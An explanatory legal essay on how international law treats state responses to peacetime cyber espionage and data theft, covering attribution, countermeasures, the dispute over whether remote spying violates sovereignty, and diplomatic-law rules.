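# International law on state responses to peacetime cyber espionage and theft

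## How international law treats a wrong between states

Cyber espionage is the covert copying or observing of data in another state's computer systems, by a state or on its behalf, without destroying or altering that data. Many governments do it in peacetime, and no treaty forbids it in general terms. But international law regulates much of what states do to one another, and it allows a wronged state to respond in certain ways, some of which would otherwise be unlawful. So a government that finds foreign hackers in the network of a ministry or one of its companies has to work out whether the other state broke a rule, because some of its possible responses depend on that.

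### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature, and states make most of it themselves. They write treaties, which bind the states that join them. They also create customary international law, which is unwritten and forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*, and it separates law from habit. For example, governments refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors and believe the law requires this, whereas they send condolences when a foreign leader dies without thinking the law obliges them to.

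In its commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, says that a state's obligations can come from general principles of law and unilateral promises as well as from treaty and custom. France, for instance, bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by declaring that it would. A state is responsible for breaching an obligation from any of these sources.

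International law on espionage rests mainly on custom, which is hard to determine when states act in secret. States that spy do not announce their operations, let alone explain why they consider them lawful. Victims often say little too. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council announced that it had stopped a series of attacks on the country's aviation, energy and education sectors. This was the third such campaign to become public that year, and the council did not name a culprit. *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026), an opinion article in The National, says the omission was probably deliberate because an accusation can be legally awkward.

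This silence does not seem to be a safe guide to whether states consider spying lawful. Lawyers could argue that states regard it as permitted, since nearly all of them spy and few victims object on legal grounds. They could also argue that states hide and deny spying because they suspect it is not permitted. But embarrassment or the wish to protect a source would produce the same silence, and covert conduct is weak evidence of what states believe the law is.

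### What makes an act wrongful

Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles, defines an internationally wrongful act as conduct that is both attributable to a state and a breach of that state's international obligations. In the case over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, asked first how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations to the United States.

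A state can breach an obligation by failing to act. The ICJ found Albania responsible in the Corfu Channel case because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and failed to warn other states. The definition of a wrongful act also has no general requirement of damage or intent to harm. The International Law Commission left both to the particular obligation, and only some rules require damage for a breach. This matters for exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission, because the owner usually keeps the original and may have trouble showing damage. Much of the dispute over whether remote spying violates sovereignty is about whether the rule on sovereignty requires damage.

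The Commission also separated primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules govern how states must behave, such as by refraining from force, respecting embassies and keeping their trade commitments. Secondary rules determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule and what follows. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on this separation, and the ILC Articles contain only secondary rules. Whether spying is unlawful must therefore be determined from a treaty or a customary rule, such as the one on sovereignty.

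If a state breaches international law, the consequences are fairly clear. The state must stop the act if it is continuing and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology.

### When a hacker's conduct counts as the state's

Legal attribution determines whose conduct counts as the conduct of a state. It differs from the forensic work of tracing an intrusion, since an analyst may be sure which group broke in and still be unable to show how that group is connected to a government. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the 1979 revolution, required a claimant to identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". The ILC Articles contain no rules of evidence, so they give little guidance on how much proof an accusing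 government needs.

Attribution is easiest for state organs, which Article 4 covers. Anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, whether the organ is a national intelligence service, a military cyber unit or a provincial police department. This includes commercial conduct, so an intelligence officer who steals turbine designs for a domestic manufacturer acts for the state, as does one who steals diplomatic cables. An act in official capacity is still the state's even if the officer disobeys orders. In one case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, took him to their barracks when he did not pay, and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming the officers had exceeded their powers, because they had acted under cover of their official status.

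It is harder to attribute the conduct of private hackers and contractors to a state. Under Article 8, their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct complained of. Two international courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

The ICJ set the stricter test, "effective control", in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had trained, armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. Although the contras depended heavily on American money, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place.

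In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the *Tadić* case. It required only "overall control" of an armed group, which meant that a state had to do more than finance and equip the group and had to help plan and supervise its military operations. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding the criminal responsibility of individuals and which rules of war applied, not the responsibility of a state. The ICJ took a similar line in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim against Serbia, where it kept effective control rather than overall control as the test for state responsibility. Effective control is therefore the safer test for a government to rely on, though it makes it easier for a state to use hackers without being held responsible for what they do.

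Suppose a security ministry pays a hacking group, supplies its tools and helps plan its campaigns, but the group picks its own targets and breaks into a research laboratory. Under the overall control test, that relationship might be enough to attribute the break-in to the state. Under the effective control test, the victim would need evidence that the ministry directed or controlled this particular intrusion, which is the kind of evidence a victim is least likely to have or want to publish.

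State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. International tribunals have attributed a state-owned company's conduct to the state where the company was exercising public powers, or where the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result. A state-owned company that steals from a foreign rival on its own initiative would not normally meet either condition.

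Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct that it later adopts. The militants who took the American embassy in 1979 may not have been acting for Iran when they went in, but once the Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to maintain it, the ICJ treated it as an act of the state. The state must unequivocally acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, so a government that merely praises its patriotic hackers has probably not met the test. States seldom acknowledge covert operations this clearly. After a group of Israelis captured Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the state was involved.

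If the hacking cannot be attributed to a state, the state whose territory the hackers worked from may still be responsible for failing to stop them if it had a duty to do so. That claim concerns the state's own omission, so it needs a separate argument.

### Spying, theft, sabotage and malware left for later

In ordinary spying, an intruder copies or watches data to inform a government. Theft for commercial gain can use the same techniques, but the data goes to companies that want to compete with the victim. The general law of state responsibility does not distinguish between these purposes. The difference has legal effect only if a particular primary rule gives it one.

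Sabotage destroys data, alters it, or stops a system from working. Examples include Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the 2015 attacks that caused power cuts in Ukraine. The National ranks both alongside missile strikes among the gravest uses of force. It places espionage and data theft well below force, which few lawyers would dispute. It also calls them violations of sovereignty without qualification, but states disagree about that.

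Malware that an intruder places for later use is hard to classify. When the victim finds it, it has not yet caused any damage. The intruder may plan to use it to spy or to shut down a power grid in a future crisis, and the same access often allows both. A lawyer who considers only its effects so far will class it with spying, while one who considers its purpose may class it closer to sabotage. The victim has to decide how to respond before it knows which classification is right.

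Almost every state makes it a crime to spy on it, including states that run large spy services. These are domestic laws, and under Article 3 of the ILC Articles, only international law determines whether an act of a state is internationally wrongful. Prosecutors can charge a foreign intelligence officer with hacking without showing that the officer's government broke any international obligation, and a conviction would not establish that it did. The officer's government also cannot defend an operation that breached international law by citing a domestic statute that authorized it.

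### Four kinds of response

A state that has suffered an intrusion can always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break none of the responding state's legal obligations. Standard examples are expelling diplomats, restricting contacts and withdrawing voluntary aid. Retorsion does not require a prior breach by the other state.

A countermeasure is a non-forcible and normally unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop a breach of international law or make reparation for it. It is permitted only if the target state has already committed an internationally wrongful act, which requires both a breach of an international obligation and conduct attributable to that state. A state that misjudges either element may itself be acting unlawfully.

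The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea does not require anyone to have done wrong, so a victim that cannot identify the intruder might still invoke it. The peril must be real, however, and the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community.

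Self-defense is the response that can justify force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right if an armed attack occurs, and the ICJ counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. Copying data, however valuable, is very different from the usual examples of an armed attack.

### How much authority the main texts have

The ILC Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments routinely use them. The International Law Commission described its work as a mixture of "codification and progressive development", meaning that it partly records existing law and partly proposes improvements. Some provisions are firmly established as law, such as the rule on state organs, which the ICJ has explicitly called customary. Others need separate support before anyone can rely on them as law.

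Governments still disagree about turning the Articles into a convention. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarizes the debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in October and November 2025. Several delegations wanted to negotiate a treaty to provide certainty and equal participation. Others feared that negotiation would reopen rules that now work well. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, called the Articles useful guidance but said that some go beyond existing custom, without identifying which. The Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, and will not return to it until its 2028 session.

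The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, is the most detailed attempt to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Nineteen experts wrote it under the direction of the law professor Michael Schmitt, with support from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). Despite this support, the manual represents the experts' own views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. It is not legally binding, but it is influential because government legal advisers use it.

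In 2021 the CCDCOE launched a five-year project to prepare a third edition, *Tallinn Manual 3.0*, that takes account of newer state practice and official statements. It too will be non-binding. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual on cyber* (2025) reports that the two lawyers had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes by June 2025, but it gives neither an edition nor a publication date. The third edition does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026, so the 2017 text remains current.

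National positions are governments' statements of how they think international law applies in cyberspace. They do not bind other states, and a government can keep its statement vague on the points that would constrain its own spies. But these statements are direct evidence of *opinio juris*, which no panel of experts can supply. Where a clear body of state positions contradicts the Manual, the states' view should carry more weight. Collective talks have not filled the gaps. The National describes a UN working group that negotiated for five years and produced a report in July 2025 restating existing rules.

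Governments that want to write a legal position on cyber now have practical help, including a handbook developed over a year with the CCDCOE and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan (University of Exeter, *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions on cyber*). But only 37 states had published a position by October 2026 (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). The UN has 193 members, so a claim about what "states" accept on cyber espionage often rests on the written views of fewer than a fifth of them.

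## Whether remote spying violates sovereignty

A victim state that wants to take countermeasures has to identify a rule that the spying state broke. After a remote intrusion, the most likely candidate is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its territory, including the servers there. Goldsmith and Loomis's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty* (2021) quotes the editors of the Tallinn Manual as saying that the vast majority of hostile state cyber operations fall under no other prohibition. If remote spying does not violate sovereignty either, most victims will have no breach to justify countermeasures.

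Spying is a hard case because a skilled spy can copy files without changing anything. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule in its own right, which a state can break without force or coercion, or only a principle behind other, more specific rules. Those that accept it as a rule disagree about whether a remote operation must cause some harm to break it.

### The case that spying is not prohibited

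The traditional defense of spying relies on what lawyers call the *Lotus* principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The principle comes from a case about a collision at sea. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected that no rule of international law allowed this. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, ruled in 1927 that France had to find a rule forbidding the prosecution, because courts may not presume restrictions on a state's independence.

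Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, made a similar argument in a March 2020 speech, which Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reproduces. "There is no anti-espionage treaty", he said, and he took the many known cases of state spying as a sign that customary law does not forbid it either. He also thought that many states' public silence about well-known intrusions into foreign networks ruled out any common view that the law prohibits all such intrusions.

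The theft of US personnel records is a good example of that silence. In 2015 intruders copied the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected that China had directed the theft, but Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, called it "honorable espionage work". *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) contrasts his remark with the value governments now place on their data. The remark shows why a victim with large spy services of its own might not want to call such a theft unlawful. It is not evidence of what the United States believed the law to be, because Hayden had left government by then.

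Victim states have held back from alleging a breach of sovereignty even after operations much worse than spying. Goldsmith and Loomis counted at least sixteen state cyberattacks between 2007 and 2020 that put systems out of action, and twelve that interfered with government functions. They found no case in which the victim complained that the attacker had breached a customary rule of sovereignty. Georgia came closest, after Russia defaced government websites and took others offline in 2019. It said that Russia had violated its sovereignty and gone against international norms, but Goldsmith and Loomis do not count this as a legal complaint. That distinction seems rather fine, since a government that accuses another of violating its sovereignty could well mean it as a legal complaint. Even if Georgia did, it would be the only such case in more than a decade of attacks.

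Silence alone is weak evidence of acceptance. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law treat a failure to react as evidence of acceptance only if the state could have reacted and the circumstances called for it. In July 2026 Brazil told a UN meeting that the absence of a formal protest does not amount to acquiescence, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). This considerably weakens the argument from silence, though less so in the personnel records case, where the victim knew of the theft, had a suspect and was able to complain.

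The court in *Lotus* also held that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another ...". The *Lotus* principle therefore supports the legality of remote spying only if copying files from a foreign server is not an exercise of power in the state where the server is located. In *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, Terry relies on this passage to argue that remote spying is unlawful.

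### What the Tallinn experts agreed

Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, peacetime cyber espionage does not "per se" violate international law, but the method might. Most of the manual's experts thought that a spying purpose does not make an otherwise unlawful operation lawful. A minority saw espionage as an exception that makes some such operations lawful.

The majority therefore holds that a spy's method must comply with the manual's other rules. Rule 4 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, but that wording alone gives little guidance. The commentary adds two tests for remote operations. The first is how far the operation infringes the target state's territorial integrity, and the second is whether it interferes with or takes over inherently governmental functions, tasks that belong to the state alone, such as holding elections or collecting taxes.

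Most experts agreed that an operation causing physical damage meets the territorial test. They agreed that loss of functionality sometimes does, but not on how much loss is required. They reached no consensus on anything milder, including planting dormant malware. Under the resulting standard, which lawyers call an effects threshold, a remote operation violates sovereignty only if it causes damage, loss of function or interference with governmental functions.

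Quietly copying data normally falls below that threshold. A spy who copies a tax authority's records has not stopped it from collecting tax. Theft from a company falls even further below it, because Chatham House, the London policy institute, does not count private firms' activities as governmental functions. It discusses the 2014 attack on the Sands casino company in the United States, which erased a vast quantity of essential data. Investigators suspected Iran, but American authorities investigated the attack as a crime and did not accuse Iran of breaking international law.

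The experts were "incapable of achieving consensus" on whether remote espionage becomes unlawful above some level of severity, according to a passage of the manual quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations*. It is hard to see how severity could matter under the manual's own scheme, because lawfulness under Rule 32 depends on the method, and a thief can use the same method to copy one record or 21 million. An expert who wants to count severity has to treat damage to a state's security as damage to its territory, and neither test under Rule 4 clearly covers that.

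Most of the manual's experts thought that an agent who enters a country without consent and copies files there violates its sovereignty, but that an agent who takes the same files over the internet does not. Goldsmith and Loomis object that the manual cites no legal authority for this distinction and acknowledges that spying in person is widespread among states. Critics who think remote spying does violate sovereignty could also attack the distinction, since the server is in the victim's territory either way.

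### Governments that see no settled rule

The United Kingdom is the main state to deny that sovereignty is a rule that cyber operations can violate. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a principle from which rules such as the ban on intervention derive, and that it does not by itself prohibit cyber operations. Kurosaki finds that Britain also declined to accept a separate rule in a 2021 submission to the UN and a 2022 speech by its attorney general. Britain relies instead on a broad reading of the ban on intervention, which covers only coercive acts. Kurosaki points out that a rule of sovereignty would expose foreign intrusions by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to legal challenge.

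Few governments share Britain's view that sovereignty is only a background principle and not a rule. Terry notes that France, Germany and Canada have expressly rejected it, and that Britain had to add a reservation when NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule. Case law is also against it. In 2015 the ICJ held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican land, and it treated this as a breach in its own right. *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0*, an essay by one of the government experts in the Tallinn process, also defends sovereignty as a rule. The British position looks weak on this point, but it is harder to determine what the rule forbids when nobody crosses a border.

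The United States has avoided taking a firm position. In 2020 Ney found too little consistent practice to conclude that "customary international law generally prohibits such non-consensual cyber operations", meaning those below the level of force or prohibited intervention. In a slightly more cautious submission to the UN in 2021, the United States accepted that an operation below that level could violate international law "in certain circumstances", but maintained that there is "no absolute prohibition" on remote operations in another state's territory. It considered this clearest where an operation has no effects or only trivial ones. Some scholars therefore say the United States supports an effects threshold, while Kurosaki groups it with Britain.

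### Governments that require effects

Germany has adopted much of the Tallinn approach. According to Goldsmith and Loomis, its 2021 position treats operations as violations of sovereignty if they "lead to physical effects and harm" or cause "functional impairments" in another state. The Netherlands endorses Rule 4 in general but says its "precise interpretation" is "a matter of debate". Kurosaki groups Japan with these states based on its 2021 submission. He notes that the effects threshold leaves Japan room for its own "remote access and neutralization measures", which Japanese law now authorizes for cyberdefense.

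Canada accepts the Tallinn tests for sovereignty but is more explicit about spying. Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* lists it with New Zealand and the United States among the states that regard pure espionage as unregulated by international law. Most national positions do not mention espionage, so readers have to infer from the general test whether they would permit it. An effects threshold usually implies that they would.

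### Governments that prohibit any unauthorized access

The African Union's common position of January 2024 is the clearest statement of what scholars call pure sovereignty, the view that any unauthorized state access to systems on another state's territory is a breach, whatever its effects. The position, reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024), declares that "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT [information and communications technology] infrastructure" on foreign territory "is unlawful". It also rejects "a de minimis threshold of harmful effects", so a state cannot defend an intrusion by arguing that the harm was trivial.

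African governments seem to have chosen this wording deliberately. Mohamed Helal, the Egyptian lawyer who drafted it, describes the process in EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. Representatives of African intelligence services attended throughout because the drafters knew that the lawfulness of espionage was contentious. More than 200 participants had taken a training program taught partly by Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, two of the Tallinn Manual's editors, who made the case for an effects threshold. The African position rejected that threshold.

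The African Union speaks for 55 states, but treating its text as 55 separate national opinions would go too far. Its Peace and Security Council adopted the position unanimously after a working group open to all members had settled the wording, but the union also encourages members to issue their own statements. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group at the UN in July 2026, described the text as Africa's collective view and added that each state remains free to set out its own legal position. Although the union is the strongest supporter of the view that spying breaches sovereignty, it has reserved its position on whether victim states may lawfully take countermeasures.

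France and Iran held similar views earlier. According to Goldsmith and Loomis, Iran and Guatemala consider all cross-border cyber operations to be violations of sovereignty. France regards any unauthorized operation against its systems as "a violation of sovereignty". Goldsmith and Loomis question how strong the French position is, because France did not add that such a violation breaches international law and has elsewhere called sovereignty a principle. Terry reads France as a firm supporter of the strict rule, which seems the more natural reading because France has also rejected the British view.

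Even sympathetic scholars count these states differently. In *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, published by Opinio Juris, Kevin Jon Heller named only France, Iran and Switzerland as supporters of pure sovereignty before 2024 and wrote that most other states with declared positions required effects. Just Security lists Switzerland among the states that endorse the Tallinn approach.

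### Austria's middle position

Austria's position paper of April 2024 does not fit neatly into either camp. It begins with the Tallinn tests of territorial integrity and governmental functions, then adds that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against corporations, "may also violate the state’s sovereignty" (text reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)* (2024)). The word "may" stops short of a flat prohibition of industrial spying, though commentators sometimes treat the passage as one. Austria does not explain which cases would qualify.

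Austria gives an example in which state A breaks into the internal communications system of state B's foreign ministry to spy. When B finds out, it has to shut the whole system down and run a temporary replacement while technicians clean the original. Austria concludes that A violated B's sovereignty. Austria's own foreign ministry had suffered a large cyberattack a few years earlier.

The gap between the camps becomes much smaller if the cost and disruption of removing a spy count as effects of the spying. Most victims of a serious intrusion have to disconnect machines and rebuild parts of their network, so an effects threshold would cover a lot of espionage that it seems to exclude. One objection is that the victim chose to switch the system off, while the spy would have left it running. Costa Rica has partly answered this by arguing that malware inside a government network is a latent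 threat to the network's integrity, and that the victim often cannot tell whether the intruder came to collect data or to interfere. On this reasoning, the intruder forced the victim to shut the system down.

Austria's extension to companies is harder to explain. If breaking into a chip manufacturer to steal designs violates sovereignty, Just Security asks, why doesn't breaking into any other computer? Austria could answer by accepting pure sovereignty or by naming some effect of the theft, but it has so far done neither.

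### Newer positions and the UN Global Mechanism

Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea issued positions in 2025 that address sovereignty, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. At a meeting in July 2026, Mauritius said its position was awaiting approval, and Italy and Estonia said they were updating theirs. The EU told the meeting that more than 100 states now have a published position. This figure is far above the 37 national papers because it includes the members of the African Union and the EU, which issued a joint declaration in November 2024.

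This is good evidence that states accept that sovereignty applies to cyber operations, but not that they agree about spying. France and Germany both support the EU declaration, but they disagree about whether accessing a system without causing any effects breaches sovereignty.

States made these statements at the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on states' use of information technology, which held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* recounts how it replaced two decades of temporary expert and working groups. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, proposed five legal subjects for the forum to discuss and put sovereignty and intervention first. The group included states on both sides of the argument about effects, with France, Egypt, Ghana and Senegal as well as Germany, Canada and the Netherlands.

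The session made little progress on that argument. Costa Rica said that physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with governmental functions can make an operation legally significant, which is close to the Tallinn list. Israel warned against assuming that rules made for the physical world apply in the same way to data, which can cross several jurisdictions at once. Thailand and others wanted a separate group on international law, but Kurosaki reports that the United States opposed one. The subject will instead come up in a broader thematic group. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

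### Does sovereignty require damage?

Terry, Heller and the law professor Russell Buchan think the ordinary rule on sovereignty already prohibits cyber espionage, so no special rule is necessary. In their view, general rules apply to new technology unless states agree otherwise. Terry cites the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court applied the laws of war to weapons invented after most of those laws took shape. Heller and Buchan go further and argue that international law prohibits in-person spying within another state's territory. Heller admits that most scholars disagree.

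The best evidence for the view that remote spying violates sovereignty is that a violation has not traditionally required damage. A military aircraft that enters foreign airspace without permission violates sovereignty even if it only takes photographs. When a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023, senior State Department officials called it "a clear violation of our sovereignty, as well as international law" without claiming that it had damaged anything. Terry adds the example of police who investigate a crime in another country without its consent, which states treat as a violation even if the officers do no harm.

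The Corfu Channel case also supports those who say an intrusion can violate sovereignty without causing harmful effects. In November 1946 the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The sweep did Albania little harm, but the ICJ held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain had claimed a right to intervene to secure evidence, and the Court replied that such a right would "from the nature of things" belong to the most powerful states. The African Union uses that passage to argue that an effects threshold would in practice be a privilege of states with advanced cyber forces.

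Goldsmith and Loomis reply that these are separate rules about separate activities. States agreed on a strict rule for aircraft, and the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation recognizes each state's exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. Spy satellites photograph the same bases from a greater height without breaking any such rule. Goldsmith and Loomis also think a spy can secretly cross a border, and a government can send propaganda across one, without breaching international law. They argue that the word "sovereignty" cannot explain why some crossings are unlawful and others are not, so one has to look at what states do and say about each activity.

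They similarly object to the comparison with foreign police, because the rule against enforcing a state's laws abroad covers arrests, summonses and orders to hand over documents, and a spy who copies files is not enforcing anything. Terry regards taking the data as a governmental act because the victim's own police would often need a court order to get it. But a burglar also does something for which the police need a warrant, and that does not mean the burglar is exercising public authority. Terry's argument is stronger if it relies on the fact that the intruder is a state agency acting on official orders.

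The balloon is a problem for the view that a violation of sovereignty always requires harm, but it does not show that a remote intrusion counts as entering the territory. The balloon was physically over Montana and the minesweepers were in Albanian waters, while a remote hacker stays outside the country. Perhaps the effects threshold makes most sense as an answer to this difficulty, because when no person or object crosses the border, damage on the other side is what connects the operation to the territory.

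Even so, remote hacking seems closely enough connected to a state's territory to violate its sovereignty, even without damage. A hacker runs commands on a machine inside the territory, bypasses its security and makes it send out files against its owner's wishes, whereas a satellite only receives what leaves the territory. If sovereignty protects exclusive control over territory, the strict view has the better argument from principle. But international law does not rest on principle alone, and states could have accepted a different rule for spies.

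### Why secret spying does not erase the rule

States spy constantly, including those that say it is forbidden. French agencies have spied on foreign countries through their networks and disabled botnets (groups of hijacked computers) on foreign soil without permission. Iran has run several operations that would break the rule it supports. Goldsmith and Loomis argue that such conduct has to count alongside states' public statements.

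States had often broken the rules against force and intervention, but in *Nicaragua v. United States* the ICJ did not require perfect compliance for a customary rule to exist. A state that departs from a rule but pleads an exception or justification tends to confirm the rule. The rule weakens when a state instead claims that its conduct is lawful as of right.

Kurosaki applies this reasoning to denials. China denied stealing the American personnel records, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, which the US and British governments attributed to its foreign intelligence service. A government that denies spying is not claiming a right to spy, so the practice does not become legal just because many states do it and deny it. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 02* uses the same logic for diplomatic correspondence, which remains legally protected although states often spy on it, because victims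 condemn the practice and the spies offer no legal defense.

Supporters of this argument tend to overlook that it only explains how an existing rule, such as the protection of diplomatic correspondence, survives frequent breaches. It does not show that the rule on sovereignty ever covered remote copying. If states never accepted that it did, their spying is not a hidden breach, and they may be denying it for reasons unrelated to law. French spying therefore does not disprove an established rule, but it does make France's statement weaker evidence that such a rule has emerged.

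Some states have also moved from denying espionage to defending it as lawful. Ney said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory, and Canada and New Zealand have taken the same view of pure espionage. The ICJ thought that claims of right like these could change a rule, and they would help to create a customary exception for spying if other states generally accepted them. But the African Union, Iran and (in Terry's reading) France reject them, and China has told the UN that no state should engage in cyber espionage against others. A general exception therefore seems very hard to establish.

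### The weight of the states most involved

Terry also argues that an exception lacks the support of the states it would specially affect. The ICJ requires the practice behind a new customary rule to include theirs. France and Iran, both major cyber powers, support pure sovereignty, and Terry thinks that China and Russia do too. He infers this from their objection to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which in some circumstances lets one state access data stored in another without the latter's consent. He also counts African states as specially affected, because they are vulnerable to spying.

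Parts of this argument are weak. Russia told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that the unique features of the digital world do not allow existing international law to apply automatically and in full, and China called for a new treaty. These positions are hard to reconcile with the view, attributed to both governments, that the existing rule already forbids any unauthorized access. Helal himself writes that African states are not the main targets of hostile cyber operations.

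The United States and Britain run some of the world's largest signals intelligence services, and both are frequent targets of spying. If opposition from France and Iran leaves too little agreement to create a customary exception for spying, then American and British opposition should also leave too little to create a new customary rule that specifically bans remote access.

States have created neither an exception for remote spying nor a specific prohibition of it, so its legality depends on the scope of the sovereignty rule that predates cyber operations. Remote spying is unlawful if that rule covers every unauthorized act of a foreign state on the territory, but lawful if it covers only particular kinds of intrusion, such as overflight and foreign policing. Defenders of the Tallinn Manual say that anyone who wants to exclude cyber operations from the existing rule has to justify the exclusion.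 Goldsmith and Loomis doubt that any such burden exists, and add that decades of disagreement at the UN would meet it anyway.

Their paper appeared in 2021, when they could name only two or three governments that considered all unauthorized access a violation. The African position has since made their account of state opinion out of date. Kurosaki thinks custom is now moving toward pure sovereignty, and that governments will want its protection for their AI systems. Terry goes further and considers the matter more or less decided. That is probably too confident while so many Western governments still require effects for a violation and most states have not individually addressed espionage.

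### What a victim can plead

A government that has to act before the law settles would benefit from looking for effects, such as disabled security software, corrupted files or a ministry forced offline, even if it believes in pure sovereignty. Evidence of real disruption can satisfy supporters of both views, although they may disagree about how much disruption is enough.

If the spy only copied files, the victim's past statements affect how credibly it can claim a breach of sovereignty. Canada would find it awkward to make that claim over the theft of its diplomatic files after saying publicly that espionage is unregulated, and the United States would have to explain what had changed since 2020. A member of the African Union would not have this problem. The spying state's past statements can also help the victim. Iran, for example, would struggle to argue that access without damage is lawful.

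A state that takes countermeasures over copying alone still runs a legal risk, because many governments reject the view that copying alone violates sovereignty. If a court later applied an effects threshold, it would find the spying lawful and the victim's response unlawful.

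## Other rules a theft may break

Because the scope of sovereignty is disputed, a victim state can instead look for a narrower rule that the spying state broke. Several such rules exist, but most cover only part of an operation, so a state can be responsible for what one of its spies did but not for the rest of the theft.

### Agents inside the country

The CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example from the Cyber Law Toolkit, describes such an operation. Intruders copy hundreds of terabytes of technical data, emails and internal memos from high-tech companies in state A. After more than a year of investigation, A traces the theft to a military unit of state B. A diplomat at B's embassy in A took part with B's authorization. A also finds that an insider at one of the companies, a national of B, was working for the operation. The unit and the diplomat are organs of B, so their acts are easy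 to attribute to B.

The CCDCOE concludes that B broke international law through the diplomat's conduct but not through the unit's remote hacking, although both helped steal from the same companies. The breach is of Article 41 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the main treaty on embassies. It requires people with diplomatic immunity to respect the host country's laws and bars states from using their embassies in ways incompatible with an embassy's functions. Collecting information is one of those functions, but the convention allows it only by "lawful means".

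Most states' criminal laws against espionage also cover economic spying. A diplomat who hacks a local company therefore breaks local law and so breaches Article 41, as the CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law* explains. Domestic law normally does not determine whether a state has violated international law, but it matters here because the treaty requires diplomats to obey it.

To use this rule, a victim must show that the spy had diplomatic status or worked from the embassy, and that the spying broke local law or fell outside the embassy's proper functions. It does not have to show any damage or that espionage in general is unlawful. In its 2024 position on cyber operations, Austria says that diplomats may not spy in the host country and that states may not use embassy premises for spying. Austria applies the same duty to the staff of international organizations and to the national representatives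 who attend them.

The insider's case is harder because the insider has no diplomatic status, so Article 41 does not apply. A has to argue that B violated its sovereignty by using an agent on A's territory, and must show that the insider was an organ of B or acted on B's instructions or under its direction or control. An employee who copied files on their own initiative and then offered them to B would probably not meet this test. If B had instead sent an intelligence officer to plug a device into a company's network, A would have the same claim and could attribute the act to B much more easily.

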